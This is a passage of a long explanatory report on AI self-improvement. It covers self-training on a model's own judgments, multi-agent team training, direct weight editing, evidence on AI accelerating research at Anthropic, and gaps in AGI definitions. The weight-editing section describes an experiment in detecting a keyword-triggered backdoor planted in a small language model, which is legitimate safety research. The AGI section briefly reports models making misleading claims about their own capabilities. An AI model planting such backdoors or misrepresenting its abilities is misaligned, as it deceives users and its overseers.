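Gemma 3 12B did best with a different procedure, in which it revised its rejected answers until it accepted them and then trained on the last pair in each chain of revisions. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round of training on true labels. Self-training therefore achieved 5.3 of the 6.1 points gained with true labels. This comparison is more informative than the paper's figure of 98.5% of the performance with true labels, because the untrained model was already at 89% by that measure.

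Gains were much smaller outside logic puzzles. After training on its own verdicts for 20,000 mathematics and science questions, the 4B model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on one mathematics test and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on another. Many of the training questions required proofs or explanations, which can be persuasive but wrong. Qi and colleagues think the models could not reliably spot those errors, though the questions also differed from the tests in other ways.

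### Why the gains level off

Over three rounds of training on the smallest puzzles, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. The last gain is smaller than the random variation between runs, and 44.1% was the best result from four settings. The other three ended between 40.4% and 42.6%, below the second-round result. The model could still learn more, since accuracy reached 52.6% when the researchers used true labels for the third round instead.

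A hypothetical example shows how a model's judgments of its own answers can stop helping it improve. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of puzzles correctly, makes mistakes it can spot on 30%, and makes mistakes it cannot spot on the remaining 30%. It approves the correct answers and the mistakes it cannot spot, so 40 of every 70 approved answers are right. If the model is retrained on the approved answers and reproduces this mixture, its accuracy rises to 57%. In the next round, it approves everything it writes, so selection has no further effect and accuracy stays at 57% in all later rounds.

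Accuracy can also fall. Suppose the model approves only half of its correct answers but still approves every mistake it cannot spot. In the first round, it approves 20 correct answers for every 30 mistakes, so accuracy stays at 40%. By the second round, it no longer makes the mistakes it can spot, and it approves 20 correct answers for every 60 mistakes. Accuracy drops to 25%, then to 14% in the third round. The model meanwhile grows more consistent, so anyone who measured only its confidence could mistake this for progress.

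The puzzle experiments show signs of this narrowing. Self-training raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt but left its pass@32 largely unchanged. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern after short reinforcement learning on mathematics.

A better judge would delay the plateau, and the 12B model's results suggest that larger models judge better. But even Gemma 3 27B had trouble verifying these puzzles, and Qi and colleagues did not test frontier models.

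### A team made of one model

Developers can also try to get better work from a model, and so better training data, by organising copies of it into a team. Researchers at Sakana AI, a Japanese company, and the University of California, Berkeley took this approach in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Their method, MASS, has copies of a model work together and then trains the model on the team's best work. They applied it to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model of moderate size.

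The tasks were small research projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy. For each one, the model wrote a team plan specifying each member's role, the order of the work and what each member had to hand back. In a finance project, one copy might prepare the data, another look for trading signals and a third test them on past prices. The model carried out the plan, compared the result with its best so far, and used the comparison to write a new plan.

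After this search, the model ran the best plan for each task 18 times and ranked the results by comparing them in pairs. Lee and colleagues kept the top 15 from each of eight tasks, dropped one run that had stopped early, and trained the model on the remaining 119. They deleted the plans from the training text so that the model would learn to organise a team without instructions. The model successfully delegated work in 1 of 110 test runs before this training, 48 after one cycle and 87 after two.

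GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the training, compared the new model's work with the original's on three projects kept out of the training data. They preferred the new model's work 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The model also became a better judge, although it had trained only on doing the projects. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 93%.

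Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score on MLR-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning projects, rose from 1.58 to 2.40. On DSBench, which covers data analysis, it rose from 0.473 to 0.482, well within the variation between runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it fell slightly from 37.3% to 35.2%. The paper's main claim is that the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token on four research benchmarks. On DSBench, nearly all of that improvement came from shorter output.

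Lee and colleagues also trained the original model on projects it had done alone. A model trained on teamwork won 68.3% of comparisons with the original, while one trained on solo work won 64.0%, even though the solo model had about 1.4 times as much training text. This support for teamwork is weaker than it looks because the models had trained on four of the five projects in the comparison. The researchers had also used the outside judges to choose which saved copy of each model to compare.

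When GPT-5.5 took over only the judging in the search for plans, the search improved less than when it also took over writing the plans. Writing good plans therefore seems to have been harder for the original model than recognising good results. In the logic puzzles, however, the obstacle was poor judging. Research projects may be easier to judge because they produce code that runs or fails and figures that the judge can inspect.

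MASS had some outside help. The team members could execute code, so they learned from errors as well as from one another, and GPT-5.5 had written the projects. It is still the stronger case for self-training, because no better model helped select the training data and the second cycle brought a larger gain than the first. But three unseen projects and two cycles are too few to tell whether the gains would continue or level off, as they did on the logic puzzles.

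### Repairing a model by editing its weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra could change a network's weights directly, without a training procedure. They called this weight-space programming. In their most widely reported result, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, by changing 131,072 of its roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016%. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

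Astra's edit made the model repeat itself less but did not teach it mathematics. The Russian technology report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that the small model tended to repeat the same reasoning until it ran out of space. Before the edit, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, so it could hardly score above 7% however well it reasoned. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern in two of the network's layers and altered it. The share of answers that hit the limit then fell to 33.1%. When the MIT team tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in this way, that model's mathematics did not improve significantly.

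Astra also had plenty of feedback, since it could run Python code, study the small model's answers to mathematics problems and test its ideas on them. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit found this way may come more from searching through possible changes than from understanding the weights.

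*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside analysis in which Curtis Pyke found that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings for how the model picks tokens. The paper's own three-day replication at the Alan Turing Institute in London did not include this repair.

Other groups have tested edits more systematically. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gave several editing models the weights of a language model and sixteen examples of a task, with the aim of making the language model do the task without seeing any examples. It reports that the edits could match ordinary training. *WeightBench* (2026) limited how much an editor could change and how much computation it could use, to prevent trial and error. Under those limits, the editors were not precise enough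 to repair or compress large language models without damaging other abilities.

None of this is yet self-training in the strict sense, because the editor was not the model being edited. Takehi and colleagues suggested that the method might one day let a model improve its own weights, but as Goworek and colleagues point out, they did not test this.

### Networks written from scratch

The MIT team also asked Astra to write every weight of a small network that plays Breakout, an arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. Astra had to do this in one reply, without running any code. Its network, with 20,486 weights, scored 517. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

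Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To rule out the possibility that Astra was recalling a known network, they asked it for networks that could play the game with left and right swapped or with the board upside down. The new networks averaged 515 on these versions, while Astra's network for the normal game scored almost nothing on them, so copying a known network would not have produced this result.

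The comparison with ordinary training is less impressive than it sounds. Ordinary training probably scored only 25 because of poor settings. Other researchers have reported about 679 for a tuned version of PPO, though they may have counted points differently. Astra also received the game's source code, so it could work out a strategy before writing any weights.

That seems to be how it did the task. Only 815 weights in the MIT team's Breakout network were nonzero. A few units predict where the ball will land, and others move the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network Astra wrote for them back into ordinary code, and both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The network was in effect a short program written as weights. Earlier models could write such programs but could not express them as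 weights. Claude Opus 5's Breakout program scored 580, while its networks scored about 31.

When there is no simple program to translate, the method does much worse. Astra wrote networks to recognise handwritten digits, without seeing any images, and they averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same size gives 97%. People use neural networks mostly for tasks like this one, where nobody can write down the rules.

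Networks written by language models are also hard to improve afterwards. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) had language models write networks for an unpublished game. The networks played new levels well, but a single PPO update removed most of one network's success. For now, a model cannot rely on training to refine a rough network it has written.

To improve its own weights, a model would also have to read them, which is harder than writing a small network. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and gave Astra only the weights. It worked out where things were on the board but missed most of the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game, but wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them.

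The researchers then gave Astra the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared in its input. Astra could open the files but could not run any code. It identified the altered model in all ten runs when the sabotage lasted throughout training. When the sabotage came only at the end, it succeeded in seven of ten runs, which is not clearly better than guessing. Astra never found the keyword or described what the altered model would do.

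## Are AI systems speeding up the development of their successors?

Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with one obvious fault. Developing the next frontier model is a much larger job. People have to choose what to try, write the code, prepare the data, run experiments and decide which results to trust. AI systems might assist the people doing this work, finish research tasks alone, or form a loop in which each system helps to build a better one.

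Showing that an assistant speeds up research requires comparing the pace of research with and without it. Counting its output isn't enough, because a team can write more code without building better models. To show that a system can do research alone, independent experts have to accept its finished work, knowing how much help it had and how often it failed. A self-improvement loop requires progress to keep getting faster from one generation of models to the next, with the extra speed coming from the AI systems rather than from more chips or staff.

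Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". A feedback loop could begin earlier if AI assistance made each new generation arrive sooner. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before automating all of it.

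### Research tasks given to AI

In June, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. A July note from METR (2026) lists several reasons this may overstate the gain in research. AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on minor code that nobody would otherwise have written and that is worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. And researchers may be producing code because they enjoy it, even when it adds nothing to their research.

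In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and they may share the blind spots of the model they rate. The work Claude leads may also be easier than the rest. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to hand over than the ones Claude already leads.

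OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

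Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test in July 2026, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

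Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the authors may have preferred their own approach. But they knew the problems well, and unlike the companies, they were not assessing their own product. The result suggests that these agents found running experiments easier than producing research a specialist would accept. Both models were older than the ones Anthropic was using internally by the autumn.

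### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

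METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's original index models a system's score on a benchmark as σ(a(C − D)), where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to many systems and benchmarks together gives each system a value of C, even if no two were tested on the same set of benchmarks.

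Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering its other evidence as well, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the project's staff held this view, but some disagreed.

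Unreleased models account for part of the result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR dated models by when most employees could use them, so a model could count even if the public never saw it. thezvi argues that someone looking only at the public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace. The newer internal models make a lasting change in pace more plausible.

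The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that METR also varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, most of which fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because capability has no natural unit. If Anthropic's models gained 10 points one year and 19 the next, their progress would appear to have sped up by a factor of 1.9. But if points near the top of the scale represent smaller improvements, so that those 19 points equal only 12 of the earlier ones, the true factor is 1.2. METR's time horizons have the same weakness, since equal steps on the chart need not be equal steps in difficulty.

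When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR also says its figure would be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

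All of this evidence concerns tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to broader work, where models may have improved less. But it also notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

### What made progress faster

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth in Anthropic's compute was already contributing to progress before October 2025, so compute could explain the faster progress only if its growth had sped up. METR ruled this out using data on training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work.

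Other causes are harder to exclude. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, with a rough guess of 80%. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for so long. That is a reasonable argument against any single event, but it does not exclude several in succession or continued hiring.

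The interviews support both AI and hiring as explanations for the acceleration. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now test many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Employees told METR that AI mainly helped people do research and made few contributions on its own. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions might come soon. METR's assessment is therefore fairly strong evidence that AI assistance speeds up research, and evidence that AI does not yet do the central work alone.

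Outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

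Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

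METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it used free access to Anthropic's models for this work and depends on companies for future access. It disclosed that criticising redactions could affect that access. It also disclosed that a team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. None of this suggests that METR's judgment is biased towards a high figure. Anthropic's willingness to have the conclusions published just before its stock market listing doesn't establish that they are accurate.

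### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

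In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

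METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, again found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put it at about 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer unreleased models. All three figures lie within METR's confidence interval.

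Anthropic's cards and METR's assessment also measure slightly different things. METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed includes all causes, not only AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR also used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. METR's findings are therefore compatible with the statement in the September card, although they make it seem less certain.

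Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her reading is defensible, because the policy requires only that AI is a plausible cause of the doubling, but the uncertainty is too great to be sure she is right. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would provide an analysis of the pace of progress, including Anthropic's position relative to its policy.

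### Faster researchers and faster progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, roughly twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. In a METR trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed just as badly.

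Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, Anthropic's research as a whole may have sped up by less. Suppose a project takes one day of desk work and one day of waiting for an experiment. Doing the desk work 12 times as fast cuts the total from two days to about 1.08, which makes the project only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the desk work took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast.

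Researchers can partly avoid this limit by using the time they save to design better experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which research output is proportional to L^½ K^½, where L is labour and K is the compute available for experiments. If labour becomes 12 times as productive and compute stays the same, output rises by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. Doubling output would require labour to be four times as productive. In its July note, METR guesses a similar figure, about 3.5.

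Cotra argues that doubling the overall progress of models requires a larger increase, because progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each originally supplied half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If software supplied two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra assumes software must improve two to three times as fast, which means labour must be four to nine times as productive.

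She then raises her estimate to about ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work. This is close to the 12 that the staff reported, but Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and she assumes equal weights for labour and compute. If experiments matter more than she assumes, labour would have to be much more than ten times as productive to explain the same acceleration.

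### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Each generation of AI can speed up research without shortening the time needed to develop the next, because the work may also get harder. In the hypothetical cases below, the first generation takes 12 months to develop, and research speed and difficulty each change by a fixed factor with every new generation.

| Work for each new generation | Research speed | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
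|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 2 times as fast | 12 months | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 1.5 times as much | 1.4 times as fast | 12 months | 12.7 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| 2.5 times as much | 2 times as fast | 12 months | 15.0 | 18.8 | 23.4 |

Progress accelerates only in the first case. In the second, AI still makes labour twice as productive each time, but the compute for experiments stays the same, so Cotra's formula gives a speedup by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, and progress gradually slows. More compute could restore the acceleration, but the extra chips would then account for part of it.

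In July, METR published a commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a model of whether such feedback could sustain itself. In September, Cunningham and colleagues argued that the feedback was too weak to do so. The writer Ramez Naam argued the same in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. On this view, AI may make research permanently faster, but each gain doesn't produce a larger one because further improvements keep getting harder.

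METR's assessment weakens the case that nothing unusual is happening, since it includes models that outsiders could not see in September. Cotra also points out that a single gain in productivity isn't enough to sustain a faster pace. Easy improvements run out sooner, and Anthropic can't expand its human staff fast enough to compensate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing. If METR is right about the cause, a year of progress at the new pace suggests that AI's contribution has kept growing so far.

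But the doubled rate of progress could still be a single, lasting increase. In an accelerating loop, the rate would keep rising, to three times the old rate, then four. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, but its public estimate compares only the periods before and after October 2025, and its figures are too uncertain to show whether the rate rose within the second period.

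METR found no evidence of limits in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considers the risk of further acceleration significant. But it isn't confident about the bottlenecks, because its understanding of them changed several times as it received new information. Outsiders can't assess this part of the argument because Anthropic redacted the details.

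Cotra's "naive extrapolation", which assumes that the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That result depends mostly on the assumption, which METR's data do not yet support over a steady doubling. Forecasts of little change also did badly. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

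In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), responded at the end of November with limits on the company's own research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes his view that AI still can't build its successor but "may be capable of it in the near future". For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The wait would add 4% to the development time of a model generation that takes a year, but 40% to that of one that takes five weeks. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the wait.

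## Where do models fall short of an ordinary educated adult?

The models that speed up research at Anthropic don't retain what they learn in a conversation unless software saves notes for them. A person with that limitation would struggle in most jobs, however good they were at mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their definition of AGI to reveal gaps like this, which a single-subject test can miss.

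### Ten abilities with ten points each

Each of the ten abilities in that definition is worth 10 points out of 100, divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and inferring what other people believe are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation (picking up an unstated rule from feedback) are worth 1 each.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
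|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly invented facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Spatial reasoning, scanning, some perception |
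| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, speech sounds |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and simple sums |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Some versions of the paper give GPT-5 a total of 58%. Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points between the two models. The scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed were the same for both.

An ordinary educated adult would probably not score 100% either. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a full score describes someone who has mastered every area in the battery, from calculus to keeping a beat, and a college degree guarantees neither skill. Many adults would therefore lose some of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost. But they would not lose all ten points for memory storage, as GPT-5 did, since nearly everyone can recall the gist of a film the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues give no score for a sample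 of real adults, which is the comparison Burnell and colleagues want. People also grade the systems by hand, and different graders may reach different totals.

### Gaps that have narrowed since 2025

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. Anyone tracking later progress has to combine results from other tests.

Reasoning has improved most clearly. GPT-5 lost two points on induction, which ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's grid puzzles, requires. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) gives GPT-5 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 as about 18%, and OpenAI reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are also good evidence of adaptation.

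Models did worse than the average person on several visual tests reported in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). (Khoja also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.) On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. GPT-5 also scored below the human average on MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, with 59.7%. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, models did worse than most people when they were shown the images. When the patterns were described in words instead, the top models gained 15 to 40 points and beat most people, which suggests they had trouble seeing the patterns rather than reasoning about them.

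OpenAI's figures for Astra suggest that perception has since improved. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where a model must find an item on a crowded screen of professional software, Astra scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When transcribing scanned string quartet scores, Astra reached 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.19 for Sol. OpenAI gives no human results for either test, and both measure narrower skills than SPACE.

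The evidence on invented facts is harder to interpret. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts and allows no web search. Khoja and Hiscott report that Anthropic's models did this far less often and were approaching human rates. OpenAI says that Astra made misleading claims about its own capabilities in 4.2% of test cases, down from 12.2% for Sol, but a model that describes its capabilities accurately can still invent other facts.

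Khoja and Hiscott think hearing lagged mainly because the large companies gave it low priority. They point to Sesame AI, a startup whose voice models were far better than those of the leading developers in 2025.

### An average can hide a missing ability

Suppose a system scores 80% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. The arithmetic mean is 72%, which looks respectable. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes it zero.

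Fourati objects that the arithmetic mean lets great strength in one ability make up for the complete lack of another. In people, abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs storage. Fourati therefore proposes a stricter measure, built from a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s values are the scores on the n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

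The exact figure of 24% means little because it depends heavily on how zero scores are treated. The stricter averages fall to zero when any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% of full marks instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the coherence score to about 36%, even though a system that could store 1% of what an adult can would hardly be more useful than one that stored nothing.

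Fourati supports the 24% by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the second version of the grid puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This agreement was probably a coincidence. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for memory storage would have a coherence score of about 38%, however well it did on the puzzles, and Astra already scores 95% on them. The coherence and puzzle scores could stay close only if newer models had also gained lasting memory.

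A more basic problem is that any average that treats all ten abilities alike will misjudge some cases, because some abilities matter much more than others to what a person can do. A deaf adult would score near zero for hearing and so have a geometric mean near zero, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall and zero for memory storage, which they describe as having a form of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* draws the strict conclusion that the systems of 2025 fail the definition outright, because the definition requires parity across the full profile.

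### Context windows, notes and retrieval

Amnesia is a useful comparison for a language model whose weights stay fixed after training. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. His IQ stayed normal, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Still, the psychologist Brenda Milner found that he got better at tracing a star in a mirror over several days, although he did not remember practising. Such a model does not improve with practice even in this way, though software can supply it with records of the past.

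One way to do that is to put the records in the context window, the text that a model can read at once. Models have become very good at using it. In one test, a model has to pick out the right one of eight nearly identical passages in a long conversation. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on conversations of about half a million to a million tokens, while Sol scored 73.8%.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning that the model uses a strong working memory to make up for missing long-term storage. This takes a lot of computation or memory, because the model has to either process the text again or store the results of processing it. They argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. An agent that read and wrote 200,000 tokens per working day would fill a million-token window in five days.

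When the window is full, the harness has to drop or shorten something. Each compaction summary can lose details, such as why an attempted bug fix failed. If every summary kept 90% of the details that would matter later, about 35% of those in the first window would remain after ten rounds. OpenAI introduced a different method with Astra in Codex, its programming harness. Astra keeps notes across windows and can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

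This is an improvement because no information has to be lost. But the model must select what is worth writing down, and later check its notes when they might help. Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to choose its own notes, which suggests that this is still a weakness.

Retrieval works on a larger scale. A program searches a store of documents for passages related to the current question and adds them to the model's input. These passages can supply a fact that the model does not know or would get wrong, or last month's correspondence with a client. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that retrieval hides two weaknesses: the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own that grows with experience.

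### What months of experience would add

Someone who has handled insurance claims for six months remembers particular cases, which an archive could also supply. They have also become faster, no longer look up most of the rules, and can tell that a claim is odd before they can say why. Notes preserve only what somebody put into words, and a model that reads them has to work out each time what to do with them.

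The second kind of learning probably requires changing the model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that continually adjusts them, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the rest of the network. But training on new material can damage what a network has already learned. A model that learned from every conversation might also learn users' mistakes, and its developer would have to keep testing it because it would keep changing.

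Whether saved notes should count as memory depends on what one wants to know. Burnell and colleagues judge the whole system, including its harness, much as an office worker's files are part of how that person gets things done. By that standard, a system with good notes already remembers facts and preferences across conversations, but the claim handler's skill is still the hardest part to replace with notes.

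The tests in *A Definition of AGI* cover several parts of memory storage. A system has to recall the gist of stories and films, repeat short sequences exactly after a delay, and carry out a procedure it learned earlier when given the procedure's name. It also has to apply a user's corrections consistently over time without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero on all of these.

A test of learning from experience would also have to measure whether a system does a job better after three months than on its first day, with new cases each time so that looking up old answers would not help. The best-known tests of AI agents are too short for that. An ARC-AGI-3 game ends in one session, and the longest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours.

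Khoja and Hiscott consider continual learning the hardest gap to close. They expect ordinary engineering to close the others, but think this one needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on the definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

### Everyday work at a computer

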